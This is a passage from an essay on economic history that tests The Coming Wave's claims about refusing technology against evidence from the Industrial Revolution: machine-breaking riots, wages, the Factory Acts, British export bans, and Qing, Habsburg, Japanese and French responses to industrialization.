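The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines and 0.31 riots, so at 6.5 riots per machine, the machines would account for more riots than took place. This is probably because most machines never appeared in the records. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 36 had advertisements that mentioned one, so each recorded machine probably represents several real ones.

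Caprettini and Voth also found that the link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where laborers could look for other work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land. These comparisons don't use the soil method, so they are only suggestive.

Horn thinks the riots delayed mechanization. In most of southern England, threshing machines did not return to anything near their old numbers for at least a generation. The 2017 working-paper version of the study, *Rage Against the Machines*, reports that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the riot areas. The published article omits this finding, so I would put more weight on the evidence about threshing machines than on the evidence for a wider slowdown.

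### Demand and state force

*The Coming Wave* attributes the defeat of resistance mainly to demand. Carl Benedikt Frey, in *The Technology Trap* (2019), gives the state a larger role. He argues that earlier rulers often blocked machines that replaced workers because they feared unrest. The British government supported mechanization once manufacturers had gained political influence and competition between nations had made it risky to fall behind.

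Horn's comparison with France supports Frey. In 1789, as the Revolution began, crowds in and around Rouen destroyed more than 700 spinning jennies. In Troyes a crowd murdered the mayor, whom posters had accused of favoring machines, and the next day the city banned mechanized spinning. Manufacturers there dropped their plans to buy English-style machines and moved into linen and fine hand-weaving. In England, when a mob wrecked Hargreaves' machines, he set up again in Nottinghamshire, a county known for machine-breaking. Horn argues that owners responded differently because the British could count on the state, while the French had to fear a revolution. Most French textile firms put off mechanizing for about a decade, and by 1815 Britain was roughly a generation ahead.

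The riots also complicate Allen's argument that the low number of jennies in France shows they were unprofitable there, because the count he uses dates from the year after the riots. Adding back the jennies destroyed around Rouen brings the count to about 1,600, still very few compared with Britain's total. War, smuggling and shortages of raw materials also held back French industry, and earlier historians of French mechanization, such as Charles Ballot, did not think workers' hostility was a serious obstacle.

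In Britain, demand mattered most where a machine saved its owner a lot of money, and the power loom is the clearest case. Rioters burned a Manchester power-loom factory in 1792, and some historians blame that attack for the loom's slow start. But in the early 1800s a power loom was still hardly faster than a handloom, so it posed little competition to weavers. By the mid-1820s it was up to seven and a half times as fast. Lancashire crowds smashed 1,000 power looms in 1826, many more than the Luddites had, yet the number in Britain rose from about 14,000 in 1820 to at least 100,000 by 1833.

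Threshing machines saved farmers much less, and some farmers put theirs out in the open for the rioters to break. Magistrates advised farmers to stop using them, until the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, told the magistrates that machines were "as much entitled to the protection of the Law" as other property. Competition between regions also limited what workers could win. Woolen workers in Wiltshire kept gig mills out from 1802 until after 1815, but their region was losing the trade to Yorkshire.

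Demand explains why owners kept introducing better machines and why a district that kept them out could lose its trade, but it doesn't explain why the government needed 12,000 soldiers. With the old statutes in force and no troops guarding the mills, croppers could probably have kept out the shearing frame for some years. Keeping out power looms permanently would have been much harder, since cotton goods made up 42 percent of British exports by 1814 to 1816.

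### What happened to wages

In 1806 a handloom weaver earned about 240 pence a week, twice the pay of a cotton factory worker. By 1820 a weaver earned 99 pence, while factory pay had hardly changed. Acemoglu and Johnson estimate that weavers' earnings, adjusted for prices, fell to about a quarter of their level in the good years before 1800. Yet the number of handloom weavers rose to 240,000. Factories had few places for them and preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Many weavers also hated the idea of factory discipline after setting their own hours at home.

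Acemoglu and Johnson attribute this collapse largely to the power loom, but the dates only partly fit. Piece rates were already falling after 1800, when nearly all weaving was still done by hand, and factories employed only 11,000 weavers in 1820. Weaving was easy to learn, and the earlier boom had drawn in many people, so overcrowding and wartime slumps probably caused much of the early decline. The power loom then made recovery impossible. By 1830 weekly earnings had fallen to 75 pence.

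Whether workers in general did badly is more controversial. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) found that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12 percent. He named this gap after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. In Allen's model, the new machines raised the demand for capital, which pushed up profits. Owners saved and invested those profits, and wages caught up once there was enough capital for the new technology.

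Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of this. He recalculates by Allen's method that output per worker grew 39 percent, and notes that Allen's own price index implies wages rose 18 percent. Two other estimates put the rise at 35 and 46.5 percent, though Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them.

Crafts's larger objection concerns labor's share of national income. He argues that measuring it requires adjusting wages for the prices of what the economy produced, not what workers bought. The two sets of prices diverged because British exports such as cotton cloth became much cheaper, while food and rent took most of a worker's pay. On this basis, labor's share rose slightly, from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 60.2 percent in 1860, whereas Allen estimates that it fell to 44.4 percent. Profits still gained, but at the expense of landowners. Crafts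 is probably right that economists have exaggerated the shift from wages to profits. But he agrees that living standards rose slowly, and a better national average did not help the weavers.

Allen also disagrees with Acemoglu and Johnson about whether workers could have had better terms. Allen sees the lag in wages as part of how the economy grew, because profits paid for the investment that later raised wages. Acemoglu and Johnson think workers' terms depended on choices about technology and on who held power. They point out that the economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor, but had changed his mind by 1821. They also draw on Thompson's point that factories took away workers' independence and bargaining power, as well as holding back their wages. They expect AI to have the same effects if employers use it mainly to automate work and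 watch their staff, and better ones if it creates new tasks and workers can bargain for a share of the gains.

### Factory Acts, unions and votes

Workers and their allies eventually changed the terms of factory work. The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills, limited those under 13 to nine hours a day, and appointed four inspectors to enforce the rules. An Act of 1844 made owners fence off dangerous machinery, and another in 1847 set a ten-hour day for women and young people. Parliament repealed the Combination Acts in 1824 and gave unions firmer legal protection in the 1870s. Fewer than a tenth of British men could vote before 1832. Reforms in 1867 and 1884 extended the vote to many working men, first in the towns and then in the countryside.

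Acemoglu and Johnson credit the broader prosperity after about 1850 to unions, the wider franchise, and new kinds of jobs in railways and engineering. Parliament passed the early Factory Acts when few workers could vote, so the franchise can't explain them. Campaigners outside Parliament and landowners who disliked mill owners did much to get them passed, and fear of unrest may have helped. Caprettini and Voth cite research that links the Swing riots to the Reform Act of 1832, which gave more of the middle class the vote. If that is right, the rioters who broke machines on farms also affected national politics.

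*The Coming Wave* defines containment broadly enough to include monitoring and curtailing a technology, so the Factory Acts count as containment. Inspectors monitored the mills, and the law restricted who could work there, for how long and near what machinery. Mill owners had warned that shorter hours would ruin them, but the cotton industry kept growing. Mills, like early steam engines, were easy for officials to find. The biggest AI data centers are also easy to find, but the small groups that worry Suleyman and Bhaskar are not.

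The Acts did not ban any technology or restrict which machines owners could install. They also came late, about sixty years after the first water-powered cotton mills. They did nothing for the handloom weavers, who worked at home and needed wage protection. A parliamentary committee documented the weavers' poverty in 1835, but Parliament refused to regulate their wages.

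## Whether governments could block the spread of industrial technology

While the British government was sending soldiers to protect machines from the Luddites, it also banned the export of such machines. Parliament wanted British manufacturers, but not their foreign competitors, to have the new technology. Meanwhile, several foreign governments were wary of letting it in.

### Britain's attempt to keep its lead

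In 1719 Parliament made it a crime to entice skilled workers abroad, after the financier John Law recruited a large group of British workers for France. According to official notices in The Gazette, the penalty for a first offense was three months in prison and a fine of up to £100. Workers who ignored a diplomat's warning to come home within six months lost the right to inherit or buy land in Britain. From 1750 Parliament also banned the export of textile tools, and later Acts extended the ban to cotton machinery and to equipment for making metal goods, paper, glass and pottery. According to The Gazette, an exporter forfeited the tools and had to pay £200.

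Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, uses the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated enforcement, to trace these laws from 1780 to 1843. He finds that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time, despite the officials' ingenuity. At a busy port, a skilled spinner looked much like any other emigrant, and about 100,000 people left Ulster alone for the United States between 1783 and 1812. Some emigrants lied under oath. Jeremy mentions Samuel Mearbeck, who reached Boston with his cutlery tools and told American customs officers that a false oath was the fault of whoever demanded it.

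Smugglers packed machinery in separate parcels and sent it across the Channel in fishing boats. In 1824 they reportedly charged 15 to 20 percent to get a machine to northern France, so for French buyers the ban worked rather like a modest export tax. French policy could even make a smuggled machine cheaper than a legal one. The MP Joseph Hume explains in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, that France charged a 35 percent duty on machinery that Britain allowed out, but readily admitted a machine if the importer swore that it was smuggled.

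Samuel Slater learned cotton spinning as an apprentice in Derbyshire under Jedediah Strutt, a partner of Richard Arkwright, whose water frame spun cotton on rollers and could run on water power. In 1789 Slater sailed for America, reportedly posing as a farm laborer, with no drawings or models and only his memory to work from. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, had already bought copies of Arkwright's machines, but nobody there could get them to work properly, and he needed someone who had worked in a mill. Slater rebuilt the machines with local craftsmen, and by the end of 1790 he had a small mill spinning cotton at Pawtucket.

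The Foundation for American Innovation's *Unstable Diffusion* (2025) discusses Slater alongside Francis Cabot Lowell, an American who memorized the equipment in British mills about twenty years later. It suggests the bans helped American machine makers because foreign customers could not easily buy the better British product. Hansard's *Exportation of machinery* records a similar complaint from British machine makers in an 1826 debate. The petitioners had £20,000 of foreign orders they could not legally fill, while skilled machine makers were leaving to build the same equipment abroad.

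A select committee reported in 1824 that it was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to stop a determined artisan from leaving Britain, according to Hansard, and Parliament repealed the ban on artisans emigrating that year. It kept the ban on exporting machinery, largely because textile manufacturers wanted it, but let the Board of Trade license exceptions. Between 1825 and 1843 the Board received 2,098 applications and refused only about a tenth of them. William Gladstone, by then the Board's president, introduced the bill that ended the ban in 1843.

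The bans may have delayed the spread of British textile machinery, but they weren't the only cause of delay. Slater's mill came about twenty years after Arkwright patented the water frame in 1769, but in that time Americans also had to fight a war of independence and then find capital and customers. France got the jenny early, and about 1,000 British artisans and manufacturers moved there during the eighteenth century, yet French cotton spinning stayed far behind. Pseudoerasmus (2016), in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, quotes an estimate that in the late 1850s French spinners still produced only about 40 percent as much per worker as British ones, roughly Britain's level in 1830. The last ban had ended fifteen years earlier, so a gap that large must have had other causes.

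One cause was the time it took to learn the new methods. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2024) describes how French cotton spinners adopted them through trial and error. Ironmaking was similar. From 1820 the French ironmaster Georges Dufaud brought over about fifty British workers, many of them puddlers, who refined iron in coal-fired furnaces. He told a government inquiry that the Frenchmen he had trained in their twenties were less skilled and wasted more fuel, but that their children would be as good as the English. The bans probably did slow this learning, because they made experienced workers scarce and expensive. They may have kept some trades ahead of foreign competitors for several more years, but nobody has a good estimate of how many.

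Jennies were also a poor target for export controls. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blogger's notes on Jeremy's article, contrasts them with chipmaking equipment, which has thousands of parts, many of them advanced products from third countries. Any competent carpenter and smith could make most of a jenny, so Britain had no choke points like those in Suleyman and Bhaskar's third step.

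### What the Qing court refused

*The Coming Wave* counts Qianlong's rejection of British manufactures in 1793 among the failed attempts to refuse technology, but it is a weaker example than it looks. The emperor wrote to George III that China had never valued "ingenious articles" and did not need British goods. *China and Western Technology in the Late Eighteenth Century* (Waley-Cohen, 1993) argues that this was largely propaganda. Qianlong's grandfather had employed Jesuit missionaries to survey the empire and improve its artillery, and Qianlong himself had shown considerable interest in Western technology for decades. He had political reasons to hide that interest, because his dynasty, the Qing, came from the Manchu minority and ruled by military force. He guarded technical information that rebels might use and did not want to appear dependent on foreigners.

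During Lord Macartney's embassy, Britain withheld industrial technology at least as much as China refused it. According to *China and the World History of Science, 1450-1770*, Macartney's chief gift to the Qianlong emperor was a German-made planetarium that the East India Company had bought at auction, and the emperor's gardens were already full of such devices. Qianlong was much more interested in a model warship. Macartney had also brought models of Watt's steam engine but never presented them. The British had dropped a proposal to show the Chinese more British machinery because they feared the Chinese would copy it.

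Over the next fifty years the dynasty became less able to adopt expensive technology. *Expansion, Reform, and Communication in the Agrarian Empires of Asia* puts the cost of suppressing one rebellion, from 1796 to 1805, at 120 million ounces of silver, which emptied the treasury. Britain then defeated China in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842. From the 1860s Qing officials built arsenals and shipyards with foreign help, in a program they called self-strengthening.

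The Qing government did reject an industrial technology when it removed the Woosung railway. The British trading firm Jardine Matheson opened the line in 1876, and it ran about nine miles between Shanghai and the port of Woosung. Chinese officials had not authorized a railway, and the firm had acquired the land as if for a road. Passengers used the trains, but opposition grew after a train killed a man in August. The government agreed to buy the line for 285,000 taels of silver, let it run until the last payment in October 1877, and then tore it up.

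Shen Baozhen, the governor-general who had the line removed, did not oppose machinery. He had previously run the Fuzhou navy yard, which built steamships. He objected mainly because foreigners had built the railway in China without permission. This fits Waley-Cohen's view that Chinese rulers wanted Western techniques but would not surrender authority to get them. In 1881 a Chinese-run coal company opened its own short railway in the north.

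The government had stopped a working technology that people were paying to use, and trains did not return to the Woosung route until 1898. But the wider delay in building railways harmed China. When China and Japan went to war in 1894, China had roughly 200 miles of railway and Japan about 2,000. Japan won, and foreign powers then extracted concessions to build railways across China, the kind of intrusion Shen had wanted to prevent.

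### Factories and railways in the Habsburg Empire

In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe how the Habsburg emperor Francis I banned new factories in Vienna in 1802, fearing that they would fill the capital with poor and potentially rebellious workers. He also restricted imports of machinery until 1811, and he rejected a plan for a railway to the north "lest the revolution might come into the country". The empire did build an early railway between Linz and Budweis, but its bends and slopes suited horses rather than locomotives.

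Acemoglu and Robinson set out the theory behind this example in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006). New technology can make a country richer but weaken its rulers by creating new centers of power. Rulers are most likely to block a technology when they have few competitors but could still lose power. Completely secure rulers have little to fear from it, and rulers with strong competitors risk losing power if they fall behind. Blocking is less attractive under a foreign threat, because it keeps the state poor and therefore weak.

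Francis fits the theory well, but he delayed the northern railway only until his death in 1835. The next year the government let the banker Salomon Rothschild build it. Acemoglu and Robinson think the damage lasted much longer, noting that in 1883 more than half of the empire's iron still came from charcoal furnaces, when most of the world had switched to coal. Other historians are less convinced, including David Good, whose *The Economic Rise of the Habsburg Empire* (1984) finds fairly steady growth over the century, especially in the western regions. The empire also had difficult terrain and plenty of wood, so some of its charcoal furnaces may simply have made economic sense.

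### Japan before and after Perry

The Tokugawa shogunate is Suleyman and Bhaskar's most impressive example of a long refusal, but most of that refusal came before industrial technology existed. The shogunate restricted foreign contact in the 1630s, mainly to keep out Christianity and control trade. Only about the last eighty years of the policy overlapped with industrialization in Britain. Even then, some Japanese scholars read Dutch technical books, and around 1850 the domain of Saga used one to build a furnace for casting iron cannon.

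In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate had seen Britain defeat China and gave way. Over the next few years it signed treaties that opened ports to trade, exempted Westerners from Japanese courts and limited the tariffs Japan could charge. Atsumi and Bernhofen (2011) argue in *The effects of the unequal treaties on normative, economic and institutional changes* that these treaties set off the reforms that later allowed Japan to catch up with the Western powers.

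Those reforms went well beyond buying machines. Opponents of the shogunate overthrew it in 1868 and ruled in the name of the Meiji emperor. The new government abolished the domains, which had kept their own armies and revenues, and ended the stipends and privileges of the samurai. It introduced a national land tax, conscription and compulsory schooling. In 1872 it opened a railway between Tokyo and Yokohama, built with British engineers and a loan raised in London. The Japanese government controlled the railway, an arrangement that Jardine Matheson did not offer the Qing.

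In 1884 Japan collected several times as much tax per person as China, where the Qing government raised about 114 million yen from a population ten times Japan's. So even if Shen Baozhen had kept the Woosung line, China would have struggled to pay for a national rail network without foreign loans.

### Putting the technology into Japanese

Marginal Revolution's *Not Lost In Translation* (2024) describes how Japan went from exporting mostly unprocessed primary products to specializing in manufactured exports in under fifteen years. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, attribute much of this change to translation. They argue that a country could absorb British industrial technology only once people there could read about it in their own language. Hardly any Japanese engineers or foremen could learn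 a process from an English manual, and Japanese at first lacked words for many of the parts and methods. In the 1850s, the shogunate had founded an office to study and translate Western books, and the Meiji government greatly expanded the work.

To test this explanation, they compared industries that could gain a lot from the new technologies with industries that could gain little. In countries and colonies with access to written technical knowledge, comparative advantage shifted toward the first group, meaning that those places became relatively better at these industries. This did not happen elsewhere. Juhász and colleagues report in an earlier version of the paper that the shift appeared in Japan only after the government had made as much technical knowledge available as Germans had in 1870.

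Comparing industries within a country helps to rule out some other explanations. A better tax system or a stable currency should help most industries, and would not obviously favor the ones that British technology could improve most. But Japan was also hiring foreign instructors, building model factories and importing machines. These would help the same industries as the books did, so their effects are hard to separate in a single country. The results are stronger evidence that Japan needed some organized way to learn than that books alone were enough.

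The history of industrialization complicates the claim that technology spreads wherever people want it. By 1870 anyone could buy a British technical manual, and merchants in many countries would have liked to own a modern mill, but few of those countries industrialized before 1900. In Japan, the state paid to translate technical knowledge. Private firms would have been slow to do this, because their competitors could have read the translations too.

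### How Napoleon's blockade moved the cotton mills

The treaties stopped Japan from protecting its new mills with high tariffs. French spinners had similar protection during the Napoleonic Wars, largely by accident. In 1806 Napoleon closed the ports he controlled to British goods, hoping to ruin Britain's trade. British merchants kept smuggling goods in, but by longer routes. Northern France was a short sea voyage from London, but British yarn now had to reach it through places such as Gibraltar, Malta or the North Sea island of Helgoland. Supplies to the south of the French Empire were less disrupted.

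Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, uses this difference to test whether protection made people adopt mechanized spinning. She worked out trade routes from shipping reports in *Lloyd's List* and calculated how far each French department was from London before and during the wars. Because sea transport was so cheap, she counted a kilometer by sea as 0.15 kilometers by land. On this measure the average distance rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometers. She then compared 88 departments in 1803 and 1812, using the equation

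S_it = α_i + δ_t + γ ln(D_it) + ε_it

S_it is the number of mechanized spindles per thousand people in department i in year t, and D_it is its distance from London. α_i covers permanent differences between departments, such as climate, δ_t covers changes that affected all of them, and ε_it is what the equation leaves unexplained. Juhász estimates γ, the effect of distance, at about 33, so doubling a department's distance from London added roughly 23 spindles per thousand people. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of protection added about as many spindles as the average department had in 1812.

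Spinning capacity across the empire rose from 380,000 spindles to about 1.4 million. Most of the growth was in the north, especially along the Channel, while mills near the Spanish border went bankrupt. To check whether something else about the war had favored the north, Juhász also looked at woolen yarn and leather, which France traded less with Britain and where the technology had not changed, and found no similar effect. Napoleon was not trying to help the cotton industry either. He disliked its dependence on imported cotton, taxed the raw material heavily, and offered a million francs for a machine that could spin flax.

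The blockade's effects outlasted the war. Each extra spindle that a department had in 1812 because of the blockade led to 2 or 3 more in 1840 and 5 or 6 more in 1887. These estimates are less certain than the wartime result, because the blockade is a fairly weak predictor of capacity in the smaller set of departments that France kept after 1815. The published version, *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2018), also finds that the protected departments had higher industrial output per person into the second half of the century, but not later.

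Juhász thinks mechanized spinning was far from inevitable on the Continent, since in 1850 most other countries there still had much less of it than France and Belgium. But comparing French departments gives much better evidence of where mills were built than of how many France would eventually have had without a blockade. France also kept high barriers against British cotton after the war. According to figures quoted by Pseudoerasmus, French yarn and cloth prices were about 25 percent above British ones in the 1850s, even though French wages were more than a third lower. Protection had created a lasting industry, but that industry still needed protection in its home market.

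The blockade fits the argument from demand fairly well, since French entrepreneurs built mills once they could sell local yarn at a profit, much as *The Coming Wave* would predict. But a government decision had made those mills profitable, and that decision determined which towns had them for the rest of the century.

### Rivalry, refusal and delay

Some of these countries went without industrial technology because their rulers refused it, and others because they could not yet use it. The Woosung railway was already carrying paying passengers, so the government's refusal was clearly the obstacle. Rothschild likewise had the money for his railway and was waiting for permission. Before 1803, the French state paid for British machines and workers, but mechanized spinning still struggled because British yarn was cheaper and French spinners lacked experience, so France should not be counted as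 either a failed or a successful refusal.

Industrial technology reached India, but Indians had little say over how to use it. India had railways from 1853, and eventually far more track than China, because its British rulers wanted them for trade and for moving troops. Those rulers also kept tariffs low, so Indian mills never got the protection that French mills had.

Rivalry between states is the main reason to think that governments could not refuse industrial technology for long. Japan changed course after Perry's arrival, and China did so more fully after losing a war to Japan. Russia built few railways before the Crimean War of 1853 to 1856 and many more after losing it. In each case, military weakness led rulers to accept changes that they or their predecessors had resisted. By 1914, no major independent state was still refusing industrial technology.

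Rivalry explains the timing much less well. Western warships threatened China more than a decade before they threatened Japan, yet Japan industrialized first because the two states differed in what they could afford and what their rulers were willing to give up. Belgium was industrializing by the 1820s and Germany on a large scale after 1850, while Japan's modern cotton industry took off only in the 1880s. People lived whole lives within those gaps, and countries that industrialized early used that time to conquer or dominate others.

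Suleyman and Bhaskar are probably right that a single state could not refuse industrial technology forever without becoming dangerously weak. Their examples give much less support to the idea that refusal made no difference, since governments could delay a particular technology for years or decades and sometimes decide who would own it when it arrived. All these governments also acted alone. Britain never asked other countries to join its export bans, and the Qing and the Habsburgs had no agreement with their rivals to limit railways. They would have faced less pressure to industrialize if their rivals had accepted the same limits, but nobody in the nineteenth century tried that with steam engines or cotton mills.
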